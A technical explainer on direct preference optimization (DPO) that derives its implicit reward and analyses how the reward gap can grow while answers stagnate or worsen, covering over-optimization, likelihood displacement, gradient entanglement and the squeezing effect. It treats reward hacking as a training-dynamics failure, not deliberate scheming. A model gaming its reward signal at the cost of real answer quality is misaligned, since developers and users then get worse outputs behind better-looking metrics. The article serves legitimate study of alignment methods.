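# Reward hacking of the DPO implicit reward

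## What DPO trains and what its reward measures

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score answers and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO needs no separate scoring model. Its score, the implicit reward, is based on the ratio of the probability the language model currently gives an answer to the probability a fixed earlier model gives it. The method spread quickly. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant. DPO's best-known weakness is that the implicit reward can improve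 throughout a training run while the model's answers stay the same or get worse.

### Responses, probabilities and pairs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$. The model is therefore a distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, and reinforcement learning has a word for such a distribution: a policy. Because products of hundreds of small numbers are unwieldy, practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum over tokens:

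$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −139. Any single long response is therefore extremely improbable, even one that is typical of the model's output. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to one, so lowering the probability of one response raises the total probability of the others.

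Before DPO, developers usually train the model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given responses, typically good demonstrations. DPO then needs preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. In the original method, the SFT model generates both responses and people pick the better one. Many datasets now use another language model to pick instead. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the chosen responses for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 came from an outside model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much smaller one, Qwen 3 0.6B.

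### From preferences to a loss

A pair says which response won but not by how much. The usual bridge from such comparisons to a numerical reward is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

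Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a response whose reward is 2 higher than the other's has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

RLHF fits a reward model to the pairs under this assumption and then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

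Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the SFT model from which the policy starts. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

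This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so one can merge them and divide by $-\beta$, which turns the task into minimizing the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

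where $Z(x)$ only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. In terms of this distribution the quantity to minimize equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$: the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. The size of $\beta$ matters a great deal in that exponent. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original experiments, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds of one response against another by about 148; at $\beta = 0.5$, the value for the summarization task, it multiplies them by 2.7.

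The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The step that makes DPO possible is to solve it for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both members of a pair answer the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. Now put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and call $\rho_\theta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ the log-ratio of a response. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

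$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(y_c) - \beta\,\rho_\theta(y_r)\big)\Big]$$

The implicit reward of a response is $\beta$ times its log-ratio. The loss applies $\sigma$ to the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. This difference is the reward gap, which many papers call the margin. At the start of training, the policy and the reference are the same model, so every log-ratio is zero and so is the gap. The loss is then $-\log \tfrac12 = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$, regardless of the data or $\beta$.

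Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110, and after some training the policy gives them −115 and −125. The log-ratios are +5 and −15. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −1.5, so the gap between them is 2 and the loss on this pair has fallen to 0.13.

Each gradient step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{gap})$. The weight is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and almost zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide gap. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important because training without it can ruin a model. On a summarization task, their samples from a model trained this way end with one word repeated over and over.

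### What the implicit reward measures

DPO's reward omits the cancelled term, so it equals the reward of the original problem only up to an amount that depends on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this omission does not reduce expressive power. If the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward function can be written as $\beta$ times a log-ratio after a shift that depends only on the prompt, and exactly one such shift exists. The proof establishes which rewards this form can represent, but it does not guarantee that training on a finite set of pairs will find the right one. The loss also depends only on the difference between a pair's two rewards, so it does not determine their absolute levels.

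The implicit reward measures how much training has changed the likelihood of a response. It is zero when the policy and the reference model are equally likely to produce the response, and positive when training has made the response more likely. Its average over the policy's own responses is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is never negative. A policy that has moved away from the reference model in any direction therefore gives its own responses a positive reward on average. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that the average over the reference model's responses is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is never positive.

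The change in log-probability that the implicit reward measures can still carry information about quality. Like the log-probability, the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it can be traced to specific parts of a response. The same paper tests this on a correct summary of a forum post about a salary negotiation, with two errors added: a wildly inflated offer and a management post in place of an entry-level one. The trained model's rewards for the wrong tokens stood out, while those for the other tokens barely changed. This demonstration is qualitative and uses a model of 2.8 billion parameters, but it is enough to show that the implicit reward can reflect quality.

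### Reward hacking with and without a reward model

Reward hacking is an older idea than DPO, and it presupposes a true objective that is hard to measure and a separate proxy that stands in for it. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, under which hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They also call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and find that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant. A usable definition therefore has to say which proxies were reasonable to begin with. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF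 is the SFT model. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimizing such a proxy yields less true reward than the base policy achieves.

Over-optimization is a weaker condition. It begins when raising the training score further stops improving true quality or starts to harm it, though the policy may still be much better than it was at the start. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, its proxy score kept rising, while its gold score rose and then fell. In their runs, adding a KL penalty acted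 like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

In that experiment, the policy kept generating new responses for a frozen reward model to score, and some of the scores were too high. In standard DPO, the policy generates nothing during training, and no separate reward model scores unfamiliar responses. The policy and the implicit reward are the same network, so each update changes both. The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues is also awkward to apply, because at the start the implicit reward is zero for every response and correlates with nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes reward hacking as "not well-defined" for DPO and related methods.

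Even so, policies trained with DPO do deteriorate. The original DPO paper noted a slight decline late in training in one of its dialogue experiments and left open whether this was over-optimization. The 2024 study trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, at seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference, much as the gold scores had in 2022. When $\beta$ was small, which ties the policy only weakly to the reference, the best results often came after training on a quarter of the data.

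The comparison between the training score and a judgement from outside the loss carries over to DPO. The implicit reward has been over-optimized when the reward gap on the preference pairs keeps growing but the policy's own responses stop improving. If those responses become worse than the reference model's, the stricter term "reward hacking" also applies.

### What "lowering reference probabilities" can mean

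The reference probability is the denominator of the log-ratio, so a smaller one means a larger reward. Training cannot lower it in standard DPO, because the reference model is frozen and only the policy's parameters change. Lambert notes that developers can compute the reference log-probabilities once, before training, and store them. A fixed reference is near-universal. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes it as common to reinforcement learning methods and DPO, with the initial SFT model as the reference. Saying that a model "gains reward by lowering reference probabilities" can still refer to three real events, which are discussed below.

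One is a fall in the policy's own probabilities. In the pair above, the chosen response became more likely. If the policy had instead moved to log-probabilities of −130 and −140, the log-ratios would be −10 and −30. The gap and the loss would be the same, but the chosen response would be about 22,000 times less likely than at the start. Falls like this are common in practice. In the summarization runs of Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses both fell after SFT, but those of the rejected responses fell faster, so the gap widened throughout. When the chosen response loses probability while the loss improves, that probability has to go to other responses, which is usually called likelihood displacement.

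A response can also have a high implicit reward because its reference probability was low from the start. If the reference model gives a response a probability of one half, the policy can at most double it, which caps the log-ratio at 0.69. A response that starts at one in a million has far more room to rise, so its log-ratio can be much larger.

Finally, developers can change the reference model. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) updates the reference during training, either by blending the policy's parameters into it at every step or by copying the policy over it after a set number of steps. *sDPO* (2024) trains in stages, with a better-aligned reference model at each. Both methods are meant to improve the result, but they change what the reward measures. Copying the policy over the reference resets every log-ratio to zero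 and the loss to $\ln 2$ without changing the policy's answers, so implicit rewards from before and after the copy have different zero points and do not belong on the same curve.

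## How the reward gap can grow while the answers get no better

In this example, a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The preference data contain a single comparison for it, in which B beats A. The table shows the reference model and two policies that have the same DPO loss.

| | A (rejected) | B (chosen) | C (unseen) | Log-ratio of B minus log-ratio of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
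| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Policy 2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 1.20 |

Policy 1 moves probability from A to B, as intended. Policy 2 cuts B's probability to a third of its original value and answers with C 86% of the time. Both policies make B 2.5 times as likely as A, compared with 0.75 times under the reference model, and for a given $\beta$ the DPO loss depends only on these two ratios. At $\beta = 0.1$, both policies have a reward gap of 0.12 and a loss of 0.635, so a developer who watches only the gap and the loss cannot tell the policies apart.

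Whether policy 2 is a failure depends on how good an answer C is. Each policy is the exact solution of the original RLHF problem for some reward. For policy 1 that reward places C between A and B, and for policy 2 it places C above B by $2.15\beta$. The data contain no comparison with C, so they give no reason to prefer either. If C is a good answer, policy 2 is an improvement by luck, but if C is evasive or garbled, the model has become much worse without any increase in the loss.

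### Infinitely many policies with the same loss

Any policy that gives A a probability of $a$, B a probability of $2.5a$ and C the remaining $1 - 3.5a$ has the same loss as these two, whether it never produces C or almost always does. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. A policy that minimizes the DPO loss still does so if we shrink the probabilities of all the responses the data contain for a prompt by one common factor and divide the freed probability among the other responses in any way. The factor is one fifth in the two-policy example.

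RLHF does not allow this freedom, because its KL penalty covers everything the policy produces, including C. The two policies above have KL divergences of 0.12 and 0.70 from the reference model, so RLHF penalizes them differently. The DPO loss evaluates the policy only on the responses in the pairs.

In their 2024 study of over-optimization, Rafailov and colleagues use linear algebra to explain why the DPO loss does not fix the log-ratios. They write the log-ratios of all possible responses as one long vector. Each comparison becomes a row with +1 at the chosen response, −1 at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else, and DPO becomes a logistic regression on the products of these rows with the vector. There are far too few rows to determine the vector. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 200-token response can take about $10^{940}$ forms, and a dataset typically compares two of them per prompt.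 Lowering the log-ratios of all the seen responses to a prompt by the same amount changes none of the products, because the +1 and the −1 in each row cancel. The lost probability can then go to unseen responses. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the loss can have infinitely many minima that place weight on unseen responses.

Their smallest example has three responses and two contradictory comparisons, $y_1$ over $y_2$ and $y_2$ over $y_1$. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probabilities, the loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probabilities. A policy that splits all its probability evenly between $y_1$ and $y_2$ achieves this, and so, in the limit, does one that puts all its probability on $y_3$. The contradiction gives the loss a minimum at a finite gap. When the comparisons agree, as in the two-policy example, the loss has no minimum. It keeps falling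 as the gap grows, so training can widen the gap indefinitely.

The same study includes an experiment on a toy language, a tree of 27 sequences, each made of three choices among three options. Rafailov and colleagues first trained a small recurrent network on three demonstration sequences, then applied DPO with one comparison between two of them. A substantial share of the probability moved to a few sequences outside the pair. They saw the same tendency with IPO and SLiC, two related methods that apply a different function to the reward gap, and at $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The DPO results were noisy. In one run the chosen sequence kept much of its probability, and repeated runs with identical settings moved different amounts elsewhere. One would expect such variation from a loss that does not determine the final probabilities, although the experiment deliberately exaggerates the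 shortage of data.

### What one step does to one pair

Training starts from the reference model and follows the gradient, so which of the policies with equal loss it reaches is not random. In the simplest setting, this path leads almost to policy 1.

Suppose that every response is a single token and that the model stores one freely adjustable number for each, its logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient of $\log p_c$, the log-probability of the chosen token, with respect to the logits is $\mathbf{1}_c - p$, where $\mathbf{1}_c$ is a vector with a 1 at the chosen token and zeros elsewhere. DPO follows this gradient for the chosen token and goes against the corresponding one for the rejected token:

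$$(\mathbf{1}_c - p) - (\mathbf{1}_r - p) = \mathbf{1}_c - \mathbf{1}_r$$

The probabilities cancel. A step of size $s$ raises the chosen logit by $s$, lowers the rejected logit by $s$ and leaves all others alone. The new probability of the chosen token is

$$p_c' = \frac{p_c\, e^{s}}{p_c\, e^{s} + p_r\, e^{-s} + (1 - p_c - p_r)}$$

The denominator is always smaller than $e^s$, so the chosen token gains probability at any step size. In the two-policy example, steps of this kind raise the log-ratio difference to 1.20, with probabilities of 0.21 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.28 for C.

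The loss alone therefore doesn't explain Policy 2. The main candidate explanation is that responses in a real language model share the same parameters instead of each having its own logit, so an update aimed at one response also changes the probabilities of others. In a small experiment, Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair. The chosen response gained probability, the rejected one lost it, and most others barely changed, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also gained probability. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many of the chosen responses lost probability. They attribute this partly to similarities between responses, because the update for one pair can change the probabilities of similar responses in other pairs.

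### When the chosen response falls as well

Similarity can cause the same trouble within a single pair. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the effect gradient entanglement and derive when it occurs. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response with respect to the model's parameters. A DPO step on the pair moves the parameters by $k\,(g_c - g_r)$, where $k$ is the learning rate times $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{gap})$. For a small step, the change in any quantity is roughly the inner product of its gradient with the movement of the parameters, which gives

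$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) \approx k\,\big(\lVert g_c\rVert^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \approx k\,\big(g_c \cdot g_r - \lVert g_r\rVert^2\big)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $k\,\lVert g_c - g_r\rVert^2$, which is never negative. To this approximation the gap therefore grows at every step, whatever the two responses do individually. The chosen response loses probability when the inner product $g_c \cdot g_r$ exceeds $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$, that is, when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected one is longer. Gradients with only two components are enough to show every case (changes in units of $k$):

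| $g_c$ | $g_r$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 1) | +4 | −1 | +5 |
| (2, 0) | (3, 1) | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| (3, 1) | (2, 0) | +4 | +2 | +2 |

In the middle row, the inner product is 6 and the squared length of the chosen gradient is 4, so the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 2. The log-probability of the rejected response falls by 4, so the loss still improves. In the last row, both responses become more likely, which is a separate problem if the rejected response is dangerous. Yuan and colleagues report that in practice the rejected gradient is often longer than the chosen one. When they trained Mistral 7B with DPO to summarize forum posts, both log-probabilities tended to fall.

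Two responses have similar gradients when they share many tokens. Suppose the correct answer is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment". At the first word, the model chooses between two tokens in the same context, so the calculation with free logits applies and "Positive" gains probability. The word "sentiment" appears in both responses, and training pushes it up after "Positive" and down after "Negative". The push on a token's own logit is proportional to one minus its probability. If "sentiment" has probability 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative", the downward push is therefore twice as strong as the upward one. If the two contexts are so alike that both pushes act on nearly the same parameters, the word becomes less likely even in the correct answer. Yuan and colleagues prove a result of this form for responses that differ in one token, assuming that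 the model finds the shared tokens more likely after the chosen token than after the rejected one. The chosen response loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

An experiment tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small, an early and tiny language model, to label the sentiment of short statements. When the answers were single words, the chosen answer became more likely during training. Its probability fell when both answers ended in "sentiment", and fell further when they ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical.

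In the runs with shared endings, the chosen answer lost probability even though the measured gradients satisfied the inner-product condition, under which it should have gained. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the small-step approximation is too loose. The experiment supports the claim that shared tokens lower the chosen answer's probability, but the condition does not reliably predict when this happens. A score called CHES, described in the section on choosing and filtering pairs, estimates a similar overlap from the model's internal embeddings.

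### Where the probability goes

Entanglement explains how both members of a pair can lose probability, but it does not identify the responses that gain it. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, looked for those responses. They trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and random sentences. Nearly all of these log-probabilities fell during DPO.

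Their explanation, the squeezing effect, comes from the softmax function. Suppose that training only pushes token $y$ down, with no chosen token to pull up. A step of size $s$ changes the logits as follows:

$$z_y' = z_y - s\,(1 - p_y), \qquad z_i' = z_i + s\,p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to the probability its token already has. The most likely of these tokens therefore gets the largest increase, and after rescaling, its probability can rise while every other token's falls. The table shows the effect of one step of size 5 on four tokens.

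| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After a step against token 4 | 0.971 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.000003 |
| After a step against token 1 | 0.183 | 0.638 | 0.166 | 0.012 |

The step against token 4 had only 0.01 of probability to remove, but token 1 gained 0.27. Most of that came from tokens 2 and 3, which the update did not target. The step against token 1, by contrast, raised all three of the others. A step of 5 is large, but smaller steps work in the same direction. For a very small step, a token other than $y$ gains probability only if

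$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

The threshold is 0.53 when token 4 is the target, and only token 1 exceeds it. If the target is token 1 instead, the threshold is negative and every other token exceeds it. The threshold is higher when the distribution is more concentrated and when the target is less likely. Ren and Sutherland observe that squeezing becomes stronger under the same two conditions. They also prove that, whatever the distribution, the target's probability always falls and that of the most likely other token always rises.

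Both conditions are common in DPO. Pretrained models concentrate most of their probability on a few next tokens, and many datasets contain rejected responses from other models or from people, which the policy would rarely generate. To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen response. This sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes of DPO training through the data. The rise shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated, but not that any sensible answer became more likely, since the most likely tokens at successive positions need not form a coherent text. A more concentrated model is also more prone to repeat itself, which may explain the looping outputs that some DPO-trained models produce.

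A further experiment by Ren and Sutherland comes closer to a causal test. If unlikely rejected responses cause the squeezing, making them more likely before DPO should weaken it. They ran supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, and compared the result with a model fine-tuned on only the chosen ones. In the model trained on both, the other responses they tracked lost probability more slowly, and the predictions became less concentrated. This model was slightly worse before DPO, with a win rate of 47%. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. The test used one model of 1.8 billion parameters and left degenerate outputs out of the comparison, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the direction of the results fits the explanation.

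Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the analysis leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. When the chosen and rejected tokens compete in the same context, that push cancels the squeezing exactly, as the calculation with free logits showed. But the two responses share a context only up to the first token at which they differ. After that point, training pushes each rejected token down in a context where it pushes no chosen token up, so squeezing can occur. How strongly the squeezing spreads to other contexts depends on the model's shared parameters, and no exact formula exists for this effect. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the analysis to the parameters and finds that updates against rejected responses make the residuals (the differences between the model's predictions and the target tokens) grow fastest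 in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

### The growing push against the rejected response

Squeezing is worse for unlikely targets, and DPO makes its own targets less likely as it proceeds. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, argue that the process feeds on itself. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and compare the results:

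$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)} \bigg/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)} = -\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}$$

When the two responses are equally likely, their gradients are equally large. When the chosen response has a log-probability of −115 and the rejected one −125, the rejected response's gradient is about 22,000 times larger. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit (for $\beta$ below 1), while the chosen response's gradient vanishes. Yan and colleagues derive three properties from this, the "3D" of their title: a drastic drop in the rejected response's probability, a degradation of training into only suppressing rejected responses, and a dispersion of probability to unseen responses.

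A small network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts illustrates the sequence. Eight responses started with a probability of 0.12 each, and the other two never appeared in the preference data. Early in training, the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. Later, the chosen responses also lost probability, and the two unseen ones gained it.

However, the ratio of 22,000 greatly overstates the imbalance in a language model. An optimizer adjusts parameters that determine logits, rather than adjusting the probability of a whole response directly. Converting the gradients to logits multiplies each by the probability of its response, which cancels the ratio. Yan and colleagues concede in an appendix that the gradients for individual token logits are of the same scale for both responses, though they maintain that the three properties still affect generation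 over many tokens. A milder imbalance remains, because the size of the gradient on a token's own logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability. If training has raised the probability of a chosen token to 0.90 and lowered that of a rejected token to 0.01, the sizes of their gradients are in the ratio 0.10 to 0.99.

The weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{gap})$, which multiplies both pushes, should eventually stop them, but with a small $\beta$ this happens much later. At $\beta = 0.1$, a log-ratio difference of 10 means that the rejected response has become 22,000 times less likely relative to the chosen one. Yet the reward gap is only 1, and the weight is still more than half its initial value. It does not fall to 1% of that value until the difference reaches about 53. Training can therefore keep suppressing a response long after the policy has almost stopped producing it. *Learning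 Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, attributes squeezing to such "easy negatives", where the loss is already small but the rejected response still contributes disproportionately to the gradient.

If unlikely rejected responses are the problem, pairs that the model itself generated should do less damage. Yan and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with two sets of pairs. Baichuan2-33B generated all of the first set. The second paired solutions from the original dataset with wrong answers from a weaker outside model. For the smaller Baichuan2-13B, whose outputs resemble those of the 33B model, the share of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks rose from 32.2% to 37.1% with the first set and fell to 26.8% with the second. Baichuan2-33B improved with both sets, from 44.5% to 47.5% with the first and to 46.6% with the second. The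 two sets also differed in style and difficulty, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of low starting probabilities.

### When displaced probability does harm

The probability of chosen responses can fall while a model's answers improve. In the summarization runs of Rafailov and colleagues, win rates at first rose while the implicit reward of held-out chosen responses fell. Some decline is expected in these runs, because supervised fine-tuning had trained the reference model to imitate the chosen responses. They therefore resemble the reference model's own outputs, whose average implicit reward is never positive.

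Whether a drop in the chosen response's probability is harmful also depends on where the response came from, as Yuan and colleagues point out. If people picked the better of two samples from a half-trained model, it is unclear whether the chosen one should become more likely, and both may need to become less likely as better answers become more likely. If the chosen response is a correct proof, a working program or the output of a much stronger model, the policy should become more likely to produce it, so a drop is harmful.

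In either case, the preference data do not determine which responses become more likely. Squeezing shifts probability towards the tokens that were already most likely, so its effect depends on how good the model's most likely answers already were. It may make a model with sound answers sharper and more consistent, or cause a model that tends to ramble or repeat itself to do so more.

Lowering the probability of rejected responses may also be part of what makes DPO work. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates this part of the DPO update from the part that raises the probability of chosen responses. Early in training, the lowering part hindered progress, but later it influenced the model's behaviour on material outside the training distribution. The paper suggests that this later influence may help DPO generalize better than supervised fine-tuning.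 If so, a remedy that removed the lowering part entirely would also lose some of that benefit.

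## Why responses the reference model finds unlikely can earn large rewards

The implicit reward depends on the factor by which training changes a response's probability, not on the absolute change. Suppose training raises the probability of one response from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$. Its log-ratio is $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, although the policy still produces it only once in 100,000 samples. If another response goes from 0.2 to 0.4, its log-ratio is only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, even though the policy now produces it in 40% of samples.

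### How high and how low a log-ratio can go

No probability exceeds one, so the reference probability sets a ceiling:

$$\rho_\theta(y) \le -\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The ceiling is 0.11 for a response with a reference probability of 0.9, 1.6 at 0.2 and 18.4 at $10^{-8}$. Responses are also limited collectively. The ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ averages exactly one over the reference model's responses, because this average is the sum of the policy's probabilities. Responses that have become at least a thousand times more likely can therefore have a combined probability of at most a thousandth under the reference model, so large rewards are possible only for responses that the reference model rarely produces.

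A response's implicit reward falls without limit as its probability approaches zero, so training can keep widening the reward gap by making the rejected response less likely. Raising the chosen response's reward has a limit because probability cannot exceed 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, a chosen response with a reference probability of 0.2 can have an implicit reward of at most 0.16. Even at that maximum, a reward gap of 2 requires the rejected response to become about 100 million times less likely than under the reference model.

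The calculation with free logits in the previous section gives the same asymmetry for a single small step of size $s$:

$$\Delta \log p_c \approx s\,(1 - p_c + p_r), \qquad \Delta \log p_r \approx -s\,(1 + p_c - p_r)$$

The difference between the two log-ratios grows by $2s$ whatever the tokens' probabilities are. If both tokens are very unlikely, the chosen token's log-ratio rises by about $s$ and the rejected token's falls by about the same amount. If the chosen token has probability 0.90 and the rejected one 0.05, the chosen token's log-ratio rises by $0.15s$ and the rejected token's falls by $1.85s$.

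The ceiling on a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' ceilings, so a long response has a high ceiling. Suppose the reference model gives 190 of a response's 200 tokens a probability of 0.95 and the other ten a probability of 0.05. The ceiling is 39.7, and the ten unlikely tokens account for 30 of it. Most of the reward that a chosen response can gain therefore comes from the few places where the reference model would have written something else. Those tokens may be the words that make the answer correct, or an unusual phrase unrelated to quality.

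### When the reward and the policy rank a pair differently

Because the implicit reward measures how much a response's log-probability has changed relative to the reference model, it can favour a response that the policy is still less likely to produce. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100. After some training, the policy gives them −115 and −105. The log-ratios are +5 and −5, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the reward gap is 1 and the loss is 0.31, down from 0.69. The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, but the policy is still about 22,000 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one.

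Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, distinguish the two criteria. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive reward gap, and ranking accuracy is the share in which the policy makes the chosen response at least as likely as the rejected one. They also derive how low the loss has to fall before the policy's own ranking is correct. Let $c$ be the reference log-probability of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one. The reward gap equals $\beta$ times the policy's log-probability difference plus $\beta c$, so the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when

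$$\text{gap} \ge \beta c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \text{loss} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

In the example, $c = 20$, and the loss has to fall to 0.127. At $\beta = 0.5$, it would have to fall to 0.000045. If the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, any positive gap preserves the order.

Even perfect training can leave the order wrong. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen response, the ideal policy satisfies

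$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 80% of raters favour the chosen response and $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is about a million, and the ideal policy is still about 460 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one. The chosen response becomes more likely only if more than 88% of raters favour it. RLHF has the same optimum, since its KL penalty is meant to preserve some of the reference model's preferences.

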